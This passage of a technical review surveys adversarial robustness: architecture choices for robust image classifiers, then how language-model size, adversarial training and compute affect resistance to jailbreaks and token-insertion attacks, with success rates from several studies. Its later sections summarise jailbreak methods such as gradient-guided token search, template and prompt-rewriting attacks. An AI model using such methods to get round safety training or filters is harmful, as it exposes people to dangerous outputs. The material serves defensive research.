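The new block applies the activation function before each convolution instead of after it. A 1×1 convolution first reduces the number of channels, and another restores it at the end. In between, the block splits the channels into groups and feeds each group's result into the next group's convolution, so different channels combine information from areas of different sizes. On a network the size of WideResNet-70-16, the block raised robust accuracy under PGD from 56.8% to 60.5% with almost no change in parameters or operations. The chained convolutions contributed the most, about two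 points.

Huang, Lu and colleagues tried 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths. Adding blocks or channels did not reliably help, but the best networks had fewer of both in the last stage, as in the earlier search. At a fixed number of operations, deep and narrow networks beat shallow and wide ones up to a point. This result is a reason to be cautious about theoretical upper bounds on sensitivity that grow steeply with depth.

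The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 100-epoch training recipe and a 400-epoch one that adds weight averaging and stronger image augmentation. The operation counts are half those that Debenedetti and colleagues give for the same WideResNets, apparently because the table counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation.

| Network | Parameters | Billion operations | 100 epochs | 400 epochs |
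|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.2 | 51.7% | 57.5% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.1 | 54.4% | 59.4% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0M | 10.8 | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 39.4 | 56.3% | 61.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 38.8 | 52.8% | 60.1% |

RobustResNet-A1 and WideResNet-28-10 need the same computation, and A1 is about two to three points better with half the parameters. I trust this comparison more than the more striking one with WideResNet-70-16, which is 14 times A1's size. A1 beats that network under the short training recipe but loses to it under the long one. The short recipe uses β = 6, which Wu and colleagues found too low for wide networks. Better training added 7.3 points to WideResNet-70-16 but only 5.0 to A1, and it reduced A4's lead over WideResNet-70-16 from 3.5 points to 1.0.

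On ImageNet, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, rebuilt ResNet-50 while holding it at about 26 million parameters. They compared more than 150 networks using a cheap training method based on a one-step attack, and kept the changes that helped. Robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 4/255 rose as follows:

- ResNet-50, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages: 30.4%
- 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks instead: 33.3%
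- 3×3 convolutions split into two groups of channels: 33.9%
- a wider first layer, with the image shrinking later in the network: 34.9%
- squeeze-and-excitation modules, which rescale the channels: 36.6%
- SiLU, a smooth activation function, in place of ReLU: 39.5%
- the first of the three normalisation layers in each block removed: 39.9%

They then gave the final design, RobArch-S, full adversarial training. It scored 44.1% under AutoAttack, 9.18 points more than ResNet-50. It also beat WideResNet-50-2, which scored 38.1% with 2.6 times as many parameters. According to Singh and colleagues' counts, RobArch-S needs about 1.5 times as many operations as ResNet-50 and slightly more than half as many as WideResNet-50-2. Quadrupling RobArch-S to 104 million parameters added another 4.8 points, about half the gain from the redesign.

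The gains in the list depend on the order of the changes and don't simply add up. Three changes to the width settings each helped alone, but all three together did worse than the best one alone. Low-compute training can also fail for reasons unrelated to how robust a design can be. When Peng and colleagues shrank the first layer's filters from 7×7 to 5×5, clean accuracy reached 59.6% but robust accuracy fell to 0.09%, because the network had learned to resist only the one-step attack. But the three networks they checked under both kinds of training ranked in the same order.

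### Smooth activation functions

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that this jump is especially harmful in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to find the attack and to update the weights. To test the idea, they borrowed the slope of a smooth function,

f(x) = (1/10) · log(1 + exp(10x)),

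which closely follows ReLU but bends gradually near zero. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack and tested it with 200 steps of PGD at 4/255.

With ReLU throughout, robust accuracy was 33.0%. Using the smooth function's slope only to compute the attack raised it to 34.5%, using it only for the weight updates gave 35.8%, and using it for both gave 36.9%. All four networks still used ReLU to compute their outputs, so the gains came from better training, not a more robust function. Replacing ReLU itself with the smooth function gave 38.7%. SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input, gave 42.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.7%.

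More computation during training did not consistently help. A second attack step added 0.6 points, but doubling the number of epochs lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

Later gains from smooth activation functions were smaller. Peng and colleagues gained 3.6 points by putting SiLU into an otherwise unchanged ResNet-50. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that smooth functions were mostly no better than ReLU on three datasets of small images under their 100-epoch recipe, even after tuning the weight decay for each function. SiLU did help under the 400-epoch recipe. The difference is probably due partly to the attack used in training. Xie and colleagues used a single-step attack, where a poor gradient does the most damage, while Huang, Lu and colleagues used seven or ten steps.

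### Squeeze-and-excitation

A squeeze-and-excitation module averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies each channel by its number. It usually improves clean accuracy, but studies report conflicting effects on robustness.

Peng and colleagues found a gain of 2.2 points when they added the module to ResNet-50. Huang, Lu and colleagues found a loss of 0.6 points under PGD on CIFAR-10. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the module on ImageNet with AutoAttack in *EasyRobust*. Robust accuracy fell from 34.9% to 33.6% for ResNet-50 and from 41.0% to 37.2% for ResNet-101, while clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points for both.

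Placement may explain part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues put the module between the last two convolutions of a block, while the standard version puts it after the last one. Huang, Lu and colleagues suspect that the module suppresses or amplifies some channels too much. They added a skip connection around it, so that the multiplier runs from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1 and can no longer reduce a channel to zero. This version improved robust accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points under PGD and by 0.5 to 1.0 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The AutoAttack comparisons are unfavourable to the standard module, and the favourable result comes from a weaker attack and training that used less compute.

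### The first layers

The stem is the part of a network that first turns pixels into features. In a vision transformer, it converts 16×16 patches into vectors. Singh and colleagues replaced this stem with four convolutions that each halve the resolution, so the later layers receive the same number of positions as before. They made a similar change to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network whose usual stem cuts the image into 4×4 patches. The new stems add fewer than a million parameters.

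Singh and colleagues trained the networks only against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, but tested them with AutoAttack under three norms. With their best recipe, the convolutional stem raised the robust accuracy of the small transformer ViT-S from 44.0% to 48.1% under ℓ∞, and that of ConvNeXt-T from 48.6% to 49.5%. The gains against the other norms were much larger. ConvNeXt-T went from 38.0% to 48.4% under ℓ2 and from 14.9% to 24.5% under ℓ1. They leave the reason as an open question.

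Peng and colleagues' results suggest that convolution alone isn't the reason. ResNet-50 already begins with a convolution and then a pooling layer, and both shrink the image. Replacing this stem with 4×4 patches slightly improved robustness, and keeping the convolution but removing the pooling improved it more. Shrinking the image gradually may matter more than the type of layer that does it.

The training recipe had a larger effect than the stem. Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from a network already trained on clean images, added heavy image augmentation, and extended training from 50 to 300 epochs. Together these changes raised ViT-S by 12.2 points and ConvNeXt-T by 11.5 with the architecture unchanged. The pretrained start also made heavy augmentation workable for ConvNeXt, which failed to train with it from random initial weights.

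Higher resolution gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change, and it made undefended networks less robust. But when Singh and colleagues tested a large, adversarially trained ConvNeXt at 256×256 pixels instead of the 224×224 used in training, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 56.1% to 57.3%, apparently because a gain in clean accuracy outweighed the attacker's advantage. At 8/255 the attacker's advantage was larger, and increasing the resolution to 320×320 lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%.

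### Mobile networks

Extra size helps mobile networks under adversarial training, at least at first, although larger undefended networks were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. Mousavi, Zoljodi and Daneshtalab (2023), in *Analysing robustness of tiny deep neural networks*, used TRADES to train versions of MobileNet-tiny on CIFAR-10. The network consists mainly of six inverted bottleneck blocks, and the standard version has 0.4 million parameters.

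| Width multiplier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.40M | 69.2% | 39.9% |
| 0.65 | 1.09M | 78.2% | 48.0% |
| 1.0 | 2.28M | 79.2% | 47.1% |

The first increase in width added 8.1 points, but the second removed 0.9. Predictions became less stable at each step, as they did in wide residual networks at a fixed β. Mousavi and colleagues also tried widening only the middle of each block, which raised robust accuracy to 46.8% with 0.52 million parameters. They report one result per setting, so small differences between the larger versions may be noise.

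Mobile networks could be weak because they are small, because factored convolutions are less robust, or because the training recipe doesn't suit them. Comparison with ordinary networks of the same size favours the first explanation. The narrowest WideResNet that Wu and colleagues trained has about half a million parameters and scored 47.8% when trained with the same loss and tested with a similar attack. The MobileNet-tiny with 0.52 million parameters scored only one point lower and needs about a third of the computation.

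Results on ImageNet give less support to the second explanation. EfficientNets use the same kind of factored convolutions and inverted bottlenecks as mobile networks. Mao and colleagues trained them with the same recipe as their ResNets and tested both with AutoAttack at 4/255. The parameter counts are approximate.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
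| EfficientNet-B0 | 5M | 61.8% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12M | 67.7% | 41.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 69.5% | 41.0% |

EfficientNet-B0 matches a ResNet five times its size, and robustness rose at every step from B0 to B3. ConvNeXt, which like EfficientNet uses depthwise convolutions and inverted bottlenecks, produced some of the most robust networks in Singh and colleagues' comparison. Xie and colleagues reported 58.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet for the much larger EfficientNet-L1, 11.6 points above the previous best, although they tested it with PGD and not AutoAttack.

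Factored convolutions may still reduce robustness slightly. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that inverted bottlenecks were never the best of the three block types they tested, at any network size. Peng and colleagues found that inverted bottlenecks made ResNet-50 less robust when used throughout, but more robust when used only in the first two stages. Splitting the convolutions into two groups of channels also improved robustness, but splitting them further gradually undid the gain. EfficientNets also have smooth activations and squeeze-and-excitation modules, so their results don't isolate the effect of the convolutions.

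The training recipe can leave a mobile network with almost no robustness. With Peng and colleagues' low-compute method, a ShuffleNetV2 with 7 million parameters reached 50.0% clean accuracy but only 0.01% robust accuracy. ConvNeXt-T reached only 10.5% robust accuracy with the same method, compared with 48.6% under AutoAttack with Singh and colleagues' recipe. A low score from Peng and colleagues' method is therefore weak evidence against a design.

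MobileNetV2 did not collapse in this way. It scored 21.9% under PGD, against 24.6% for ResNet-18, which has three times as many parameters. Both networks kept about 53% of their correct answers under attack, so MobileNetV2 scored lower because its clean accuracy was lower, not because it was more fragile. One would expect this from a network too small for the harder task.

Low capacity is the best-supported explanation for the weakness of very small mobile networks, and unsuitable training explains the outright failures. The evidence on MobileNets themselves is limited. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Mousavi and colleagues reported AutoAttack scores for them or replaced a MobileNet's factored convolutions with ordinary ones while keeping its size and training fixed.

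### Transformers and convolutional networks

Early comparisons suggested that transformers were harder to fool, but the advantage disappeared when Bai and colleagues matched model size and training more closely. They also gave ResNet-50 the smooth activation function GELU, which transformers already use. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, their adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 35.51% and the transformer DeiT-S scored 35.50%, according to figures Peng and colleagues cite.

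The match holds only for the kind of attack used in training. Singh and colleagues retested both networks, along with their own, under ℓ∞ at 4/255, ℓ2 at 2 and ℓ1 at 75. They list DeiT-S as ViT-S because the two share a design, and their ℓ∞ score for it is about a point higher.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues | 25M | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
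| ViT-S, Bai and colleagues | 22M | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29M | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 23M | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89M | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87M | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

ResNet-50 has less than half the transformer's ℓ2 accuracy and less than a fifth of its ℓ1 accuracy. Among small models, most of that gap disappears with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and a better training recipe. ConvNeXt is slightly ahead under ℓ∞, the norm used in training, and slightly behind under ℓ2 and ℓ1. Among large models, the transformer leads by seven to nine points under ℓ2 and ℓ1.

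Attention isn't necessary for this kind of robustness. Singh and colleagues also trained a version of ConvNeXt that keeps the same resolution throughout, like a vision transformer, but uses depthwise convolutions in place of attention. With a convolutional stem and 23 million parameters, it scored 45.9% under ℓ∞, 49.2% under ℓ2 and 27.8% under ℓ1. It trailed ViT-S by about two points under ℓ∞ but nearly matched it under ℓ2 and beat it under ℓ1. The layout and the stem seem to account for much of the transformer's advantage against unfamiliar attacks, at least in small networks.

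Singh and colleagues list another group's results for comparison, and these show a similarly small difference under ℓ∞. Swin-B scored 56.2% and ConvNeXt-B 55.8% after 300 epochs of training with a three-step attack. Both models have about 88 million parameters.

In *EasyRobust*, Mao and colleagues reach a different conclusion, as the top five networks under AutoAttack are all transformers. ViT-S scored 39.2% and ResNet-50 34.9%. But their basic recipe trains transformers for 300 epochs with AdamW and heavy augmentation, and convolutional networks for only 90 epochs with SGD and simple augmentation. Even so, EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, beat ViT-S by 2.5 points with about half as many parameters.

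The training recipe can easily produce a gap of that size. ViT-S with its original patch stem scored 36.6% when Bai and colleagues trained it, 39.2% in *EasyRobust* and 44.0% with Singh and colleagues' recipe. This 7.4-point range is several times the ℓ∞ difference between transformers and modern convolutional networks trained the same way.

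## Size and robustness in language models

Adversarially trained image classifiers become more robust as they grow, slowly but fairly steadily. Size has a less consistent effect on language models. Without safety training, a larger model may be harder to fool, easier to fool or about the same, depending on the task. Size helps more with adversarial training, because larger models need fewer examples to learn to resist an attack, though each example takes more computation.

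### How attacks on text differ

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the attacker has to add or replace whole tokens. The threat model therefore limits how many tokens the attacker may change, and where. Even a limit of ten tokens allows about 10^47 possible strings if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. No attacker can try them all, so the outcome depends heavily on how long the attacker searches, and several studies measure the attacker's budget in computation.

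Success is also harder to define. The usual attack on a chatbot is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A person or an automatic judge has to decide whether the answer really complies, and automatic judges make mistakes. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested 12 chat models and had a person recheck a tenth of the automatic judge's decisions. The judge and the person agreed least on the models that were jailbroken most often. Most of those models were small, so judging errors can distort a comparison of sizes.

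Classification avoids this problem because each text has a known label, and the attack either changes the model's answer or doesn't. It also allows a fair comparison across a wide range of sizes, since even very small models can learn a simple classification task well.

### Language models without safety training

The largest study of this kind comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used two families of open models. Pythia has ten sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and its classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. From Qwen2.5, a more capable family with less transparent training, they used models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Pythia on 20,000 examples of each of six tasks, and Qwen2.5 on the first four:

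- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful: in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful?
- Harmless: in which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: do two passwords match?
- WordLength: is the first of two words longer than the second?

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether Qwen2.5's chat models refuse harmful requests.

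Howe and colleagues attacked the models by adding 10 or 25 tokens to the text. The main attack uses the model's gradients to find promising tokens and then tests them. The other two attacks search without gradients, and one of them tries random tokens. On Spam, the smallest and largest Pythia models were 98% and 99% accurate on clean text, so basic ability can't explain a difference in robustness there.

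The effect of size on the Pythia models' robustness varied by task. On IMDB, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. Howe and colleagues used a weaker attack on some tasks than on others to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%, so the rates can be compared between sizes but not between tasks.

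Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and Helpful showed no clear trend. The differences between sizes were also smaller than for Pythia, partly because the range of sizes is narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set also contributed.

StrongREJECT was the exception, with larger models more robust at every step. Unlike the classifiers, these chat models had received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learned more from it. An earlier result supports this explanation. According to a summary in Canale (2026), *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no such trend. But the smallest chat model refused only 56% of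 the harmful requests before any attack, so it may have been close to complying with many of those it refused, which could also explain the StrongREJECT result.

### More effort by the attacker

Extra computation had a much more regular effect than size. Howe and colleagues fitted the relationship

s / (1 − s) = 10^b · C^a,

where s is the attack success rate, C is the computation spent on the attack, and a and b are constants for each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. If a is 0.5, a hundred times as much computation multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%.

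An attack step takes more computation on a larger model, so Howe and colleagues divided the attack's computation by the computation used to pretrain the model. For Pythia, the computation per attack step and the pretraining computation both grow in proportion to the parameter count, so this amounts to comparing models after the same number of attack steps. The value of *a* was usually smaller for larger models, which means extra computation helped the attacker less. But under the gradient-guided attack, size hardly affected *a* on PasswordMatch or WordLength, and under one of the other attacks, *a* rose with size on Spam.

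### Adversarial training with fewer examples

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the gradient-guided attack. In each round they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. They strengthened the attack each round because a fixed attack soon stopped causing errors.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers often lowers it considerably. The tasks are simple and the attacker can only add a few tokens, so these results don't show that language models in general can become robust without losing accuracy.

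Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. A model that started with an advantage kept it, but the training didn't widen the gap.

Size mattered more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, the test found no reliable resistance in models of any size, though it used only one training run per model. In another test, training against random tokens gave small models some resistance to the gradient-guided attack, but gave larger models less.

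### The cost of defending a larger model

Canale reanalysed these data in October 2026 to estimate how the computation needed for adversarial training grows with model size. Canale registered the method and decision rule before examining the results. The main analysis covers Spam and eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each. Canale measured the computation needed, including the search for attacked examples, to bring the success rate of a 128-step attack to 10% or less. The rate also had to stay at or below 10% at the next measurement, and clean accuracy had to remain within two points of its starting value.

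All 16 runs reached the target, and the cost grew as

N^0.60,

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs 10^0.60, or about four times, as much computation to reach the same target. The interval allows anything from 2.6 to 6 times.

The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, so the larger model needs only about 38% as many. Each example takes about ten times as much computation, so the defence's total computation again rises about fourfold. Pretraining computation rises tenfold, so the defence's share shrinks, from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

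The exponents for the other tasks were 0.35 for IMDB, 0.40 for PasswordMatch and 0.49 for WordLength, so a tenfold larger model needs roughly two to three times as much compute. Size seems to make adversarial training more efficient even on WordLength, where size alone gave no protection, although the WordLength estimate has a wide interval. Training against random tokens never reduced the gradient-guided attack's success rate to 10%, so no exponent could be calculated for that method.

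The biggest weakness is that the training procedure changed with model size. To keep total computation similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attack grew stronger much more slowly over the longer schedule. Canale notes that this probably inflated the computation needed to defend small models, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the schedule lowered the overall estimate. There is also weak evidence that the computation needed for defence rises faster at larger sizes. The result is good evidence that this computation grew more slowly than model size in this experiment, but extending it to models with hundreds of billions of parameters would be a guess.

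### Whether attack or defence gains more from computation

More adversarial training increases the computation an attacker needs to find a successful attack. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. When they plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 at every model size they studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%. If both sides doubled their computation, the attacker would succeed more often.

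The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. For the same amount of computation used for defence, a larger model took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

Part of the trend arises because a larger model takes more computation to run. Suppose the slope is 0.5, and a model ten times as large responds to each training round and each attack step exactly as the smaller one does. With the same computation, the defender can run only a tenth as many rounds, so the attacker needs about a third as many steps. But each step takes ten times as much computation, so the attack still takes about three times as much in total. The attacker does need this extra computation, but that doesn't mean the larger model has learned to resist attack any better.

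Canale's result adds evidence that larger models benefit the defender. A 128-step attack takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large, while training the model to resist it takes only about four times as much.

The comparison doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender would win in practice. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker's figure is the compute needed to attack a single text. The defender did worse when the attack differed from the one used in training, as real attacks usually do. Howe and colleagues also note that more efficient adversarial training methods exist and might change the slope in the defender's favour.

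### Cheap attacks on larger chat models

Each attempt to attack a larger model takes more computation, but this protects it less if the attacker needs only a few attempts. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on Qwen2.5 chat models by the computation needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests. The table shows a gradient-guided attack and one that puts the request into ready-made templates. Computation is in trillions of operations per request, and the success rates are for ten steps.

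| Model size | Gradient attack, computation | Gradient attack, success | Template attack, computation | Template attack, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3B | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7B | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much effort against the largest model as against the smallest, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. A third attack, in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, took 2.5 times as much effort and still succeeded 97% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model.

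Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against the gradient attack, but the 20-fold increase in the compute the attack needs overstates that protection. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so most of the increase comes from the extra compute for each step. The fall in the attack's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists it. The template attack's compute includes judging each answer with a separate model, and that part doesn't grow with the size of the target model. Its success rate is again more informative, and it fell by only five percentage points.

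Training made a much larger difference at a fixed size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of training. The template attack succeeded every time on the base model and 50% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Later stages undid most of this protection, raising the success rate to 67% after training on preferences between answers and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

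Safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. Prompt rewriting succeeded 98% of the time against the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 75% of the time against a version with extra safety training, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. As in classification, a failure is easy to define. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took answers that people had rejected and edited them until they scored higher than the preferred answer. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a preferred answer and counted the attack as successful if the score went up.

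They compared three published reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of which had received adversarial training as far as they knew. The 3-billion model was generally the hardest to fool, and attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased. A 3-billion model also narrowly outperformed a 7-billion one in the tests that accompany the in-context learning theorem of Zhang and colleagues. Three reward models aren't enough to establish that a middle size is best, especially since the largest started from a different generation of Llama than the other two. But the comparison does show that a larger and more accurate reward model isn't necessarily more robust.

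Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, and many attacks on undefended models eventually succeeded. Adversarial training seemed to reduce the success rate much more when fewer rounds were allowed. When they trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model against several attacks at once, the success rate of gradient-guided edits fell from 95% to 65%, but that of word substitutions suggested by another language model fell only from 99% to 97%.

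### Comparisons of chat models

Pal's results look much more favourable to larger models. When harmful requests were placed inside published jailbreak prompts, attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded 70.8% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters, 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. Llama models showed a similar decline. But Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion. Attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time against Mixtral and 25.4% against Phi.

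Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and the large ones through online services, so some of the difference may come from how the models were run. Sampling settings may also have affected Phi-3.5-mini's apparent advantage, because it always chose the most likely next token while the small Llama and Qwen models sampled at random.

Other evidence is less consistent. Pal cites HarmBench, a widely used set of jailbreak tests, whose developers found no link between size and robustness within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pal also cites a study of DeepSeek-distilled models in which a gradient-guided attack succeeded more often on larger models, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, but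 with so few models it could easily be chance. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, about half as often as on a Mistral model with 7 billion.

A better test would give models of different sizes the same data and safety training, with several training runs at each size, because chance has a large effect on robustness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters that had all received the same safety training. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in how often a model broke. The random seed used in pretraining explained another 32%, and the order of the examples in later training explained the remaining 19%. If a comparison uses only one model of each size, a difference caused by chance can therefore look like an effect of size.

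### Why tests of deployed systems don't measure size

A company's chatbot usually includes more than a language model. A filter may block a request before the model receives it, another may block the answer, and a monitor may check the model's reasoning. An attacker has to get past all of these, so an attack's success rate depends on the whole system.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four such systems in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

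| System | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The spread is more than a hundredfold, but it can't be attributed to size because the systems differ in their models, safety training and filters all at once. Some developers also don't publish parameter counts, which is why Pal had to leave the Gemini models out of the size comparison.

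Safeguards also seem to explain the difference between two versions of Grok better than size does. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer version did no better in the other four areas. If size were the cause, the improvement would probably not be confined to one subject, but new training or a new filter could easily affect only one.

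FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. This is plausible, but the test didn't switch off individual layers to measure what each contributes. It also left out attacks that adapt to a system's responses, so the two systems that withstood the test may still be vulnerable to a more persistent attacker.

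General capability doesn't predict jailbreak resistance well either. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that scores on capability tests explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and attributes the improvement in resistance to investment in safeguards. Capability is only a rough proxy for size, but the relationship would probably be closer if size strongly protected deployed systems.

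## Useful features and robust features as separate properties

Robust accuracy measures only a model's answers, so linking it to the input patterns behind those answers requires a definition of a feature that is precise enough to test. The most widely used definitions measure a feature's usefulness and its resistance to attack separately. Experiments based on these definitions suggest that ordinary networks learn many patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse. If so, the same patterns can make a network of any size both accurate and vulnerable to attack.

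### Definitions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance 1 across all images. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

This average is high when f tends to be positive on images labelled +1 and negative on the others. If both labels are equally common, it is simply the correlation between the feature and the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

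E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where the attacker chooses δ separately for each image. A useful, non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness without an attack and negative usefulness under one, so the attacked feature points to the wrong label on average.

An attacker can leave the image unchanged, so an attack can't make a feature more useful. A robustly useful feature, meaning one that still helps predict the label under attack, is therefore at least as useful on unaltered images. But a feature can predict well on unaltered images and stop doing so under attack. A feature can also be stable, meaning that an attack hardly changes its value, without being useful on either kind of image, because it may have nothing to do with the label.

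For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a simple formula for the effect of an attack. If f is a weighted sum of pixel values with weights aᵢ, divided by its standard deviation s across images, then under an ℓ∞ budget

usefulness under attack = E[y · f(x)] − ε · Σ|aᵢ| / s.

The subtracted term is the worst-case shift of a linear classifier, relative to how much the score naturally varies. It doesn't contain the label, so it depends only on stability.

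Two made-up features, an image's mean brightness and a checkerboard score, show how the properties combine. The checkerboard score averages the pixel values after giving neighbouring pixels opposite signs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and nearly cancel, so this score varies little between photographs. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.12 for brightness and 0.005 for the checkerboard score, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move either average by 0.031, which is 0.26 standard deviations for brightness and 6.3 for the checkerboard score.

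| Task | Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day or night | Brightness | 0.6 (assumed) | 0.34 |
| Cat or dog | Brightness | 0 (assumed) | −0.26 |
| Which of two cameras, if one leaves a faint checkerboard | Checkerboard score | 0.6 (assumed) | −5.7 |
| Cat or dog | Checkerboard score | 0 (assumed) | −6.3 |

Brightness is equally stable in both of its tasks, but it is robustly useful only for telling day from night. The checkerboard score identifies the camera as well as brightness tells day from night, but an attacker can make the score useless by changing each pixel by less than one brightness step.

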